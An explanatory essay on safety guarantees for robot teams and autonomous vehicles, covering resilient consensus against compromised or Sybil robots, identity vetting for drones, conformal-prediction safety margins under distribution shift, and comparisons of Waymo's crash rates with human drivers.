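ROS users have to keep outsiders off a robot's network themselves. Some research on robot teams instead assumes that an attacker already controls a few of the robots, and looks for ways the others can still cooperate. The resulting proofs hold for almost any behaviour by the attacker, but only if the number of robots it controls stays within a limit.

### Agreement by averaging

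Many team tasks depend on a shared number, such as a flying height or a meeting time. Robots without a central computer can agree on this number by *consensus*. In each round, every robot replaces its value with an average of its own value and those of its neighbours (the robots whose messages reach it). If the network is connected, the values converge.

One robot that ignores the rule can spoil this. If it sends 100 in every round, the others keep averaging that in and all drift towards 100.

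LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, designed a defence that needs only local information. The designers choose a whole number F, the number of bad neighbours each robot should be able to tolerate. In each round, a robot then does the following:

1. It finds the received values that are larger than its own and discards the F largest of them, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
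2. It does the same with the smallest of the values below its own.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own.

Suppose five drones, all in direct contact with each other, are choosing a flying height in metres. Four honest drones start at 9, 10, 10 and 11, an attacker controls the fifth, and F is 1. One of the drones at 10 receives 9, 10, 11 and the attacker's 100. It discards 100 and 9, and with equal weights it moves to

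(10 + 10 + 11)/3 = 10.33

Plain averaging would have moved it to 28. The other drone at 10 and the drone at 11 also move to 10.33, and the drone at 9 moves to 10. Over later rounds that last drone approaches 10.33 too, so all four settle there. The rule also discards some genuine values, since the drone at 10 ignored a correct 9 along with the false 100.

### What the theorem requires

The guarantee has two parts, which *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) calls safety and agreement. Safety means the honest robots' values never leave an interval set by their starting values, here 9 to 11. Agreement means those values converge to a single number. Both hold whatever the bad robots send, and LeBlanc and colleagues even assume these robots know the whole network and the other robots' intentions.

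The first validity condition limits the number of bad neighbours. If Nᵢ is the set of robot i's neighbours and A the set of bad robots, every honest robot i must satisfy

|Nᵢ ∩ A| ≤ F

The second condition concerns the network's connections. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) gives the definition. Take any two non-empty groups of robots, S₁ and S₂, with no member in common. The network is r-robust if, however one picks the groups, at least one of them contains a robot with r or more neighbours outside its own group. In symbols, for at least one of the two groups Sₖ,

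there is a robot i in Sₖ with |Nᵢ \ Sₖ| ≥ r

The theorem requires r = 2F + 1. A robot discards at most 2F values per round, so if it receives 2F + 1 values from outside its group, it keeps at least one of them. For F = 1 the network must be 3-robust, and five drones are just enough. Of any two non-overlapping groups, the smaller has at most two members, and each of those has at least three neighbours outside the group. Four drones would not be enough, because they can split into two pairs, and each drone then has only two neighbours outside its pair.

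The method can get stuck even when every robot has many links and no attacker is present. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) describes a kind of network where this happens. One example would be two groups of ten robots, with each robot linked to every other robot in its group and to exactly one in the other group. If the first group starts at 0 and the second at 10, then with F = 1 each robot receives one value that differs from its own, discards it as an extreme, and never changes its own value. The network is only 1-robust, even though every robot has ten neighbours.

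The requirement of 2F + 1 can't be lowered in general either, because for every F above zero the method fails on some 2F-robust network, according to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022). Designers of sparser or changing networks may have to accept agreement among only some of the honest followers, which the algorithm in *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025) achieves.

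### One attacker under several names

A robot counts its neighbours by the identities in their messages. In a *Sybil attack*, one attacker poses as many participants. John Douceur described the attack in 2002 for peer-to-peer computer networks, but it threatens any group that counts votes by name, including groups of language-model agents.

Suppose the attacker in the example now sends 100 under three names. The drone at 10 receives 9, 10, 11, 100, 100 and 100. With F = 1 it discards 9 and only one of the 100s, and it moves to

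(10 + 10 + 11 + 100 + 100)/5 = 46.2

The drone that started at 9 moves to 40. One round later the four honest drones are at about 63 and 68, and they keep climbing towards 100. They still end up agreeing, so a monitor that checks only for agreement would raise no alarm.

The theorem still holds, but it allowed one bad neighbour, and each honest drone now has three. Raising F helps little, because F = 3 requires a 7-robust network, which needs at least 13 members, and the attacker can simply invent a fourth name. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Continuous-Time Consensus in Fractional Robust Networks*, also studied a version that limits the share of bad neighbours instead of their number. A Sybil attack defeats that limit too, because the attacker now supplies three of the six neighbours.

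The theorem states the limit F, but the reason for believing it is easier to overlook. In a closed team, the engineers built and numbered every robot, so an attacker who captured one robot gained only one identity. If the team accepts any newcomer that announces a name, an attacker with one captured robot can announce several names and get a vote for each.

### Honest robots that come and go

Open membership also causes problems when the robots joining or leaving are honest. If one honest drone leaves the team of five to recharge, the remaining four are not 3-robust, so the guarantee against the attacker no longer holds. Arrivals are easier to handle. The slides *Toward Resilient Monitoring and Control of Distributed Cyber Physical Systems* give a rule implying that an r-robust network stays r-robust if each newcomer has links to at least r members.

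A deeper difficulty is that the theorem describes behavior over unlimited time and assumes that the honest robots stay the same throughout. In *Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Hendrickx and Martin (2017) studied averaging when membership keeps changing. They left out attackers and used a simple rule called gossip, in which two randomly selected agents meet and both adopt the average of their values. Their fixed-size model has n agents. At each step, one agent is replaced with probability p; otherwise, two agents gossip. In a replacement, a random agent leaves and a newcomer arrives with a value drawn at random from a distribution with variance σ².

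Without replacements, each meeting reduces the expected variance among the agents by a fraction 1/n, so disagreement fades to nothing. With replacements it never does, because newcomers keep bringing in values that have not been averaged with anyone's. Hendrickx and Martin therefore proved a result about the expected size of the disagreement, V, instead of convergence. For large n, the argument comes down to a balance. A meeting removes about V/n, and a replacement adds about (σ² − V)/n, so the average change per step is

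[−(1 − p)V + p(σ² − V)]/n = (pσ² − V)/n

This is zero when V = pσ². If one step in twenty is a replacement, about 5% of the newcomers' variance always remains. The typical distance from the average is the square root of the variance, or about 22% of the newcomers' spread σ.

Hendrickx and Martin accept that the closed model is reasonable when membership changes rarely compared with the time needed to agree. An engineer can check this by estimating how many agents will be replaced before the team agrees. For example, a closed team of 25 needs about 113 meetings to cut the variance to 1% of its starting value. If one step in twenty is a replacement, about six of the 25 agents will have been replaced by then, so the closed model is a poor guide.

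They also considered a team that only grows, with an average of five meetings between arrivals. For a large team, the remaining variance is σ²/6. It would have been σ²e⁻⁵, about 25 times smaller, if the same agents had all assembled first and then held the same number of meetings. The model is idealised, since any two agents can meet and departures are random. The results are averages over many possible runs, so they don't show how far a single team might deviate from the average.

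In *Evolution of Descriptors in Open Multi-Agent Systems for Gossip Interactions and Beyond*, Monnoyer de Galland, Martin and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to teams whose size varies. They proved that the long-run expected disagreement is at most roughly σ² divided by the number of meetings per departure. With twenty meetings per departure, that limit is again about 5% of σ². If agents arrive at a steady rate and nobody leaves, the expected disagreement does tend to zero, because each newcomer affects it less as the team grows.

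### The best accuracy an open team can reach

A better algorithm than gossip would reduce the error, but not below a certain limit. *Lower bound performances for average consensus in open multi-agent systems (extended version)* (Monnoyer de Galland and Hendrickx, 2019) derives a minimum error for any algorithm that estimates the average value of the agents currently present. It assumes that the agents have unlimited memory, share a common clock, know the team's size and the rates of change, and can send each other everything they know.

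Even so, information goes out of date. If an agent last had news of a colleague a time T ago, and each agent is replaced at an average rate λᵣ, the colleague is still there with probability e^(−λᵣT). The best possible estimate of that colleague's value then has an expected squared error of (1 − e^(−2λᵣT))σ². To get a bound for the whole team of N agents, the 2019 paper makes a very generous assumption, that an agent learns the current value of everyone present each time it talks to anyone. If each pair talks at an average rate λ_c, the mean squared error is at least

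(N − 1)/N² · σ² / (1 + (N − 1)λ_c/2λᵣ)

If each of ten robots has sixteen conversations on average before it is replaced, the first factor is 0.09 and the denominator is 9, so the minimum is 0.01σ². The typical error is at least 10% of σ, however good the software. Real robots would do worse, because one conversation doesn't give a robot information about the entire team.

A later paper, *Fundamental Performance Limitations for Average Consensus in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Monnoyer de Galland and Hendrickx, 2020), gives tighter bounds for agents that communicate in pairs and covers the period before the system reaches a steady state. Engineers can use such bounds to reject a specification early. If a task needs the robots to agree to within 5% of σ and the bound is 10%, the team must communicate more or change members less often.

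None of this work deals with attackers, and the two problems are hard to solve together. In the drone example, an honest newcomer at 30 looks much like an attacker. If its value is the largest that the others receive, they discard it, even though its arrival has changed the average height of the team's honest members. The robots need some evidence other than the numbers they receive to tell who is real.

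### Radio fingerprints and collective vetting

A fake identity has no transmitter of its own, and Gil and co-authors based a defence on this. *Crowd Vetting* (Mallmann-Trenn, Cavorsi and Gil, 2020) describes and extends that defence. A robot makes a small movement, such as spinning on the spot, while it receives messages. Its antenna then works like an array of antennas and measures the directions from which a signal arrives. Messages from one transmitter arrive from similar directions whatever names they carry, so the robot can estimate whether a sender is unique.

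This replaces the limit on the number of identities with a condition on radio measurement. Each reading must be better than chance, with a probability of at least 1/2 + ε of being right, where ε > 0 depends on the quality of the signal. The method can't expose a compromised robot that uses only its own name, because its signal is unique. An attacker with several transmitters in different places would presumably pass as well.

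Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues add a step in which robots use one another's assessments of their neighbours. Each robot first collects readings over several rounds and provisionally trusts every neighbour whose readings average at least one half. The robots then exchange their lists. Each robot decides whether to trust a neighbour by majority vote among the robots it provisionally trusts that have assessed that neighbour.

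One of their examples has 10 honest robots, 5 compromised robots that use only their own names, and 100 detectable attackers, counting both fakes and the robots that create them. All are in contact with each other, and ε is 1/3, so each reading is right at least five times in six. The robots needed 10 rounds with vetting and 22 without it to reach correct lists with a probability of at least one half. With 1,000 honest robots and the other groups enlarged in proportion, they needed 6 rounds with vetting and 43 without it. A probability of one half is a low standard for safety, but running more rounds increases the probability.

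The vote adds further conditions. Among the neighbours that two robots share, honest robots must outnumber compromised ones that use their own names, because those can lie in the vote. The readings must be statistically independent, but a metal wall might distort many of them at once. The proof also assumes that the sets of honest and malicious robots don't change while the algorithm runs. Fixed membership is therefore a condition again, though a team is much more likely to keep the same members for ten rounds than for an entire mission.

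### Different kinds of hardware

*On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (Mitra, Ghawash and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that lets a network of sensors track a changing physical system. One version does not rely on a count of attackers. It assumes instead that an attacker who finds a flaw in one type of device can take over any number of devices of that type but none of another type. A device that receives values from at least three types sorts them, then works inward from each end, discarding values until it reaches one from a different type than the value at that end. For example, if the three highest values were false 100s from the same type, it would discard all three.

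Mitra and colleagues suggest that this could also deal with one attacker who impersonates many devices, with the added condition that each device knows its neighbours' true types. If the type is just another field in the message, an attacker can fake it as easily as a name. A real deployment would need some way to verify hardware, as well as three kinds of device with no shared flaw.

### Drones that check for a body

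A drone can check a map it receives by flying to the area shown, but it has nothing to compare a proposed flying height with. Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues (2026) based their defences on this difference in *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces*. In their simulations, a team (usually eight drones) explores a building, tunnel network, forest or cave. Each drone shares its map and announces which unexplored area it is heading for, so that the others go elsewhere. The messages are unsigned, and drones may join or leave.

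One compromised drone creates fake teammates that claim areas and report nonexistent walls. Without a defence, eight crude fakes left 25% of the space unexplored on average, compared with 0.2% when there was no attacker. In offices, where a few doorways lead to many rooms, 45% went unexplored, compared with 8% in open forests. The mission ended early, without any lost messages or crashes, because the honest drones' maps showed nothing left to explore.

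The researchers tested defences that build on one another. The table gives the median number of false cells (20 cm cubes) in each honest drone's map. The attacker here runs four careful fake drones, which join one at a time, describe plausible rooms and pass on real map data under their own names.

| Rule added | Offices | Tunnels |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17,496 | 122,971 |
| Compare received maps with what the drone sees, and reject identities that are too often wrong | 2,445 | 66,507 |
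| Look for a drone where an identity says it is | 1,152 | 54,662 |
| Trust an identity only after seeing its body | 164 | 38,925 |
| Ignore data from every identity whose body is unconfirmed | 53 | 120 |
| No attacker and no defence | 60 | 107 |

The first rule alone restored exploration to at least 99.4% on average across the main tests, but thousands of false cells remained in the maps. Measuring only the explored space would not have revealed them. The last rule, a quarantine, reduced the false data to the normal level, but it increased the time honest teams took to explore 90% of a map from 134 to 155 seconds.

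The quarantine relies on each body being evidence of a separate teammate. To exploit this, the researchers had each fake report a position 30 cm from a real drone. Other drones then saw a body about where they expected one, and 782 false cells per map survived. Adding a rule that ties each body to the identity with the closest reported position cut this to 57. The rule needs fresh, accurate position reports, because at the drones' top speed of 1.5 m/s, a report 0.2 seconds old is already off by 30 cm. Mahesh and colleagues didn't test an attacker who adjusts the fakes' positions to exploit such delays.

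A drone under quarantine can also accept an identity if two other drones, whose bodies it has seen, report seeing that identity's body. When two compromised drones ran four fakes each, 1,386 false cells per map remained. Mahesh and colleagues think the two drones vouched for each other's fakes, though they didn't isolate the cause. If they are right, the witness rule makes the defense depend on a limit on the number of bad robots, as the 2013 theorem did, but an attacker now has to capture a second machine to exceed that limit.

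In 2,350 simulated missions, the defences caused a drone to wrongly reject an honest teammate only twice. However, the researchers chose most of the settings by hand during development, using maps that may include some of those in the final tests. They also assumed that each drone knows its own position exactly and that an attacker can't take over an identity already in use.

One safety result from the simulator depended on simplified physics. In 2,290 missions with drones modelled as moving points, none hit an obstacle. The researchers then ran 60 missions with realistic flight dynamics, and eight drones crashed. The software meant to keep them away from walls did not account for the distance a drone travels while braking.

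The tests also largely did not cover open membership. The design allows drones to join and leave, but every honest drone took off at the start and stayed for the whole mission, so only the fakes joined late.

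## Collision avoidance calibrated on one site's data

The theorem by Mitsch and colleagues assumes only that obstacles stay below a top speed, so the robot has to allow for a person heading straight at it. In a crowd, that could leave it almost no room to move. *Conformal prediction* can give a smaller margin. Engineers record how far people were from their predicted positions, and the robot keeps that much extra distance. Because the recordings come from one place, the margin may be too small elsewhere.

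### From past errors to a safety margin

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built a planner for mobile robots and self-driving cars on this idea. It works as follows:

1. A neural network learns from recorded walks to predict where each person will be over the next few moments.
2. The engineers run the network on other recorded walks, which it has not seen, and note each error, meaning the distance between the predicted and the actual position.
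3. They sort the k errors from smallest to largest and choose a failure probability δ, such as 5%. The margin C is the error in position p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In use, the planner adds C to the distance that the robot must keep from each predicted position.

With 99 recorded errors and δ = 5%, p is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest error. The guarantee for a new error R is

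P(R ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ

The 95% guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the old and new errors is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any place when all 100 errors are sorted, and in 95 of those places it is no larger than C, the 95th smallest of the 99 old errors. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and the network doesn't have to be accurate, because a poor network produces a larger margin. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but an error from a different building or a different kind of crowd may not be exchangeable with the old ones.

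The 95% is also an average over the recordings the engineers might have made. If the errors are independent, the true coverage of a margin calculated from 99 recordings typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points.

A journey involves many predictions, so Lindemann and colleagues divide δ by the number of time steps. For 20 steps, the prediction at each step may fail only 0.25% of the time. With 99 recordings, the rule sets the margin at the 100th smallest error, which doesn't exist and is treated as infinite. The engineers need at least 399 recordings to get a finite margin.

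Dividing δ in this way is cautious. Lindemann and colleagues used 2,000 recordings in a simulation with three pedestrians, and the pedestrians stayed within the margins at every step in 498 of 500 test runs (99.6%), well above the promised 95%. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) describes a later planner with smaller margins, which covered 973 of 1,000 test runs, compared with 984 for the original method. In one example, the original planner could no longer find a permitted path to its target two steps after setting out. The original safety theorem doesn't apply in that case because it assumes a permitted path exists at every step.

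Lindemann and colleagues also tested a simulated car at a junction with four pedestrians. The car broke the distance rule in one of 100 runs, fewer than the roughly five the theorem allows. However, they calculated the margins for 30 steps instead of the full 60, used the smallest of several similar margins, and let the planner relax the distance rule. The result is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover this modified planner.

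### The same margin at a second site

Suppose the prediction errors in a hospital corridor follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.3 m, so that small errors are common and large ones rare. The share of errors above C is then e^(−C/0.3). Setting this to 5% gives

C = 0.3 × ln 20 ≈ 0.90 m

The owner then moves the robot to a railway station, where people hurry and change direction, and the mean error is 0.6 m. With the same margin, the share of errors that exceed it is

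e^(−0.90/0.6) ≈ 0.22

The margin now fails about 22% of the time instead of 5%, and it would have to be 1.8 m to restore 95% coverage. Even a mean error of 0.4 m would have raised the failure rate to about 11%.

A failure means a person was further from the predicted position than the margin allowed. Many failures are harmless because the person moved away from the robot or the robot was not nearby. The change does not appear in the hospital recordings or the planner's calculations, but an operator who compared predictions with what people did would find about 22 failures in 100 instead of 5.

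### What "no assumptions" covers

Lindemann and colleagues describe their method as making "no assumptions on the underlying trajectory-generating distribution". The distribution can have any shape, but they make two numbered assumptions about it. The recorded walks must be independent draws from the distribution that the robot will meet, and the robot's own movements must not change that distribution. In a remark after the main theorem, they repeat both assumptions and acknowledge that a robot too close to a pedestrian could violate the second. The abstract does not mention these assumptions.

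Any method that uses only the hospital data needs a condition like this. Whatever margin those data give, every error at a second site could exceed it without changing the hospital data. A guarantee for the second site needs either an assumption about how the two sites are related or data from the second site.

### A shift caused by the robot

The second assumption can fail even if the robot never leaves the hospital. Suppose the engineers made their recordings while the robot passed close to people, who stepped aside for it. With the new margin it keeps 0.9 m further away, so people have less reason to step aside and may cut across in front of it. The recordings only show how people behave around a robot that passes closer. The engineers can record again and recalculate, but the recalculated margin changes the robot's paths again, and people may react to those too.

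In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) describe a "chicken-and-egg" problem in which a car's safety margin affects how a pedestrian moves, and the pedestrian's movement determines what margin the car needs. They simulated a car and a pedestrian who veers away from it, using predictions that ignored this reaction. The coverage target was 90%. A fixed margin of about 0.54 m, calculated from runs in which the pedestrian did not react, had coverage close to zero. Recalculating the margin after every 1,000 runs also gave coverage near zero in the early rounds, but coverage recovered once the margin settled. A corrected method kept coverage at the target with a margin of about 0.78 m.

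Coverage was near zero, but many of the prediction failures probably caused no collisions, because the simulated pedestrian always moves away from the car. A real pedestrian might instead stop in the road or hurry to cross first.

In a second simulation, one drone flew among five others, and none of the methods led to a collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other five had learned to fly among drones that avoid collisions, so a change in the first drone's margin hardly affected them. The size of the shift therefore depends on which agents share the robot's space.

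### Reweighting the recorded errors

If the second site differs only in how often certain circumstances occur, the engineers can give more weight to recordings from the circumstances that are common there. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each recorded error in proportion to

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Here x stands for the circumstances of a prediction, such as how crowded the corridor is, and p_old and p_new are their probabilities at the two sites. The margin is then a quantile of the weighted errors. (Similar weights can carry test scores over to a new population.)

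*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives two conditions that replace exchangeability. People must behave the same way at both sites in the same circumstances, and the engineers must know w. They can estimate w from observations at both sites, but then the margin depends on how accurate the estimate is. *JAWS* (2022) adds that anything that can occur at the new site must also have been possible at the old one.

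*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the standard method also requires a new distribution that does not depend on the recorded data. The method therefore does not cover the hospital robot, because the robot's margin comes from the recordings and then changes how people move. The paper describes an extension that allows one round of such feedback, but people must still behave the same way in the same circumstances.

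Reweighting can require much more data. Suppose 10 of 100 hospital recordings come from crowded moments, and half of all moments at the station are crowded. Crowded recordings get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and the others 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of recordings gives

(Σw)² / Σw² ≈ 36

so the 100 recordings are worth about 36. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that this loss makes the actual coverage more variable.

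The method also reserves some weight for the new situation. In a crowded moment at the station, that weight is 5/105, or 4.8%, so a 95% margin must be the largest of the 100 recorded errors. If 60% of moments at the station were crowded, the reserved weight would be 5.7%. No finite margin would then reach 95%, and the planner would have no permitted path.

In the earlier station example, reweighting works only if the errors are larger because the station is more crowded. If commuters walk less predictably than patients in equally dense crowds, reweighting doesn't correct for that.

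In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) pursued the same aim by generating artificial data to match the new site. In their simulation, a car shares a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents. The car measures how fast they move sideways, and a generative model produces prediction errors typical of that speed. Margins based on these generated errors still led to safety violations when the car planned its whole route at the start. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where coverage was poor, probably because the car could react to agents that had left their predicted zones.

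### Margins that allow for a limited shift

Engineers who can't describe how a new site differs may still be able to limit how much it differs. Rahaman and colleagues write the larger margin as

C_robust = C + Δ(r)

where r is the greatest distance allowed between the old and new distributions of errors, and Δ(r) is the extra margin this requires. For the measure of distance in their experiments, r means that no error grows by more than r metres when the two distributions are matched, so Δ(r) is simply r.

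The guarantee depends on the limit on r, which replaces the assumption of exchangeability. At the station, the engineers need an extra 0.9 m to restore 95% coverage. If they guess 0.3 m, the margin is 1.2 m and still fails about 14% of the time. If they guess 3 m, the robot may be unable to move.

Rahaman and colleagues say that nobody can know r without prior knowledge. They estimate it from data for the new conditions or, if no such data exist, from data for the most similar conditions. In ten altered versions of the corridor, both of their methods for choosing r kept near-perfect safety and reached the 90% coverage target. The older fixed margin led to frequent violations when the car planned only once.

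The ten versions differed in small, regular steps, and the generative model had trained on every second one. Four of the other five lay between versions in the training data. The experiment is therefore better evidence about intermediate conditions than about a new kind of site.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a similar correction for the shift that the robot causes itself. After a round of runs, they calculate the ordinary margin q and set the next one to

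r_next = q + β × (change in the robot's plan)

The number β limits how strongly other people or robots respond to a change of plan. If κ combines this with how strongly the plan responds to the margin, a shrinking margin satisfies

r_next = q + κ(r − r_next)

In the drone simulation, κ was 0.6 and the first margin r was 8 m. The first round gave a q of about 1.31 m, so the next margin was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 ≈ 3.82 m. Cutting the margin straight to 1.31 m might have changed the other drones' behavior so much that 1.31 m was too small. By the fifth update, the margin had fallen to about 1.02 m.

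This requires a safe initial margin, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose to get by choosing a very large one. It also requires a valid β, but a pedestrian who suddenly runs once a car comes within a certain distance could break any such limit, because a tiny change in the car's plan can decide whether they run. Each update needs many runs with an unchanged plan (200 for the drones and 1,000 for the car), which would be slow on a real street. Their proof that the margin eventually settles applies only if κ is below 1/3. The drone test did not meet this condition, so they observed the margin settling there but had not proved that it would.

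### Adjusting the margin during use

A robot can also correct its margin as it goes. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, brought this approach into robot planning. In its basic form, the robot checks each prediction once it sees where the person went, and then updates the margin q:

q ← q + γ(miss − δ)

Here "miss" is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the margin adjusts. With γ = 0.1 m and δ = 5%, each miss adds 9.5 cm and each success removes 0.5 cm, so the margin is stable when one prediction in twenty misses. Starting from a margin of 0.9 m at the station, the robot would need roughly 50 checked predictions to cut the failure rate from 22% to 10%, and about 185 to reach 6%. The margin grows only after a miss, and some misses may be dangerous.

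The method requires the robot to observe its errors instead of assuming exchangeability, and its guarantee is weaker as a result. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so failures may cluster in the most crowded moments. A robot could achieve 95% average coverage while ignoring the people around it, by using an infinite margin on 19 steps out of 20 and no margin on the twentieth. The guarantee alone is therefore little evidence of safety, and tests of how the robot behaves matter more.

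Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, give a more explicit guarantee for a refined version. Over T steps, the share in which the robot gets too close to someone is at most

δ + r_T + (share with an undetected person) + (share with no certified action)

An action is certified if it respects the current margins. The term r_T tends to zero slowly. If a tuning constant in its formula is 1, r_T is still about 23 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 11 after a million. A smaller constant reduces r_T but also makes the margin jump to infinity sooner when misses accumulate. No action can be certified while the margin is infinite, so those steps count towards the last term, which has no limit.

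Guo and colleagues also measured how much caution slows a robot. In a simulated crowd of eight people walking towards the robot, the method by Dixit and colleagues took 102 seconds on average, compared with 39 for CoCoNav. It had few collisions but never reached the goal in time, while CoCoNav succeeded in 90% of runs and had no collisions. Each setting had only ten runs, so seeing no collisions is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%. In a different setting with eight people, CoCoNav's collision rate was 10% in one comparison and 20% in another.

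*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) tested online adjustment in crowds that moved differently from those in training. The robot learned by trial and error, with a penalty for entering the zones around people's predicted positions. The zones were ellipses, which can stretch in the direction where predictions are worst, while an earlier method, GenSafeNav, uses circles. The table shows the share of simulated runs that ended in a collision.

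| Crowd | GenSafeNav | Li, Guo and Li |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| People crossing the robot's path | 26.8% | 21.4% |
| People merging into a narrow stream | 19.9% | 13.3% |
| People who speed up midway | 30.1% | 24.3% |

Both methods kept adjusting their margins, and the new one did better in every crowd, but its collision rate was still roughly six to eleven times as high when the crowd changed. Harder traffic may explain part of the increase, since the people crossing the robot's path walked at about 1.8 m/s, compared with at most 1.2 m/s in training.

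Coverage also fell: ten seconds into the runs with crossing pedestrians, the circles contained the pedestrian's next position 52% of the time and the ellipses 74%, against a target of 90%. Li, Guo and Li had capped the size of the zones so that the robot could still find a way through, and they acknowledge that the cap breaks the nominal guarantee. If the robot at the station had a 1 m cap on its margin, its failure rate would never drop below about 19%, however long it kept adjusting.

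## Driverless cars in new cities and situations

A driverless car's *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions that its manufacturer says it was designed for. The manufacturer chooses the ODD, and regulators may add limits. In mid-2024, the ODD of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, covered nearly all non-freeway streets with speed limits up to 50 mph in parts of four urban areas (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024, *Dynamic Benchmarks*). The cars did not drive when fog, rain or blowing sand exceeded certain thresholds.

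An operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions in which a driverless car is designed to operate, but not what the car must do in them. It also can't list everything a car might meet on an ordinary street. A funeral procession or a police officer directing traffic by hand is inside the domain unless the manufacturer excludes it. A city official can therefore check whether a street is within the ODD, but not whether the car can handle everything that happens there.

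### Parts designed before the car

Car parts raise a similar problem because a supplier often designs a part without knowing which car it will go into. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a *safety element out of context*. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the car, and the buyer must confirm each assumption for the actual car. If an assumption is false, somebody has to change the part or the car and redo the safety analysis.

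Suppose a supplier designs a brake controller that shuts down when it detects an internal fault. Its safety analysis assumes that a backup brake takes over within 100 milliseconds, but the carmaker measures its own backup at 150. At 50 mph, the car would travel another 1.1 m without braking, so the carmaker can't rely on the supplier's analysis until one of them fixes the mismatch.

The carmaker gets a list from the supplier and must check it, whereas the buyer of the warehouse robot got only a sales brochure. The list still contains only what the supplier thought of. Another limit is that ISO 26262 deals with faults, but a car can misjudge a scene even when every part works as designed. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such misjudgments.

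### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas. The latest comparison, which Waymo (2026) announced on 24 September, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June. It is limited to surface streets and includes crashes regardless of fault. The table gives the rates for crashes with any reported injury, inside or outside the Waymo car.

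| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

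The published counts imply that Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. If we account only for chance variation in Waymo's count, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. For serious injuries, the counts are 3 and 58, and the interval is wider, at roughly 85% to 99%, because there are far fewer events.

Drivers don't report every injury crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury benchmark on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74%. The figures for airbags and serious injuries are not corrected this way.

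The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's crashes over about 50 million miles with those of human drivers. Its researchers read the federal crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where IIHS cautioned that the sample was small.

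Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that critics object to the comparison because the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think it mostly shows that modern automatic braking works. In response, Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer cars explain little of the difference. The drivers of those newer cars still include drunk and distracted people, though, and Waymo says it can't calculate a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

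### Adjusting the human benchmark

A fleet that drives mostly downtown will have more crashes per mile than one in the suburbs, even if both drive equally well. Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 8 downtown, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 3.2. A driverless fleet with 4 crashes per million miles looks 25% worse. But if the fleet does 60% of its driving downtown, humans with the same mix would have had 5.6 crashes per million miles, so the fleet's crash rate is 29% lower than theirs.

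Chen and colleagues, who work at Waymo, made this adjustment with real data. They divided San Francisco, Los Angeles and the Phoenix area into squares of about 1.27 km², calculated the human crash rate in each, and averaged the rates, weighting each square by Waymo's mileage there. The adjustment raised the human rate of police-reported crashes in San Francisco from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, or 38%. It raised the rate by 21% in Los Angeles and 14% in Phoenix. The rate for serious injuries rose by 47% in San Francisco but showed no clear change in Los Angeles.

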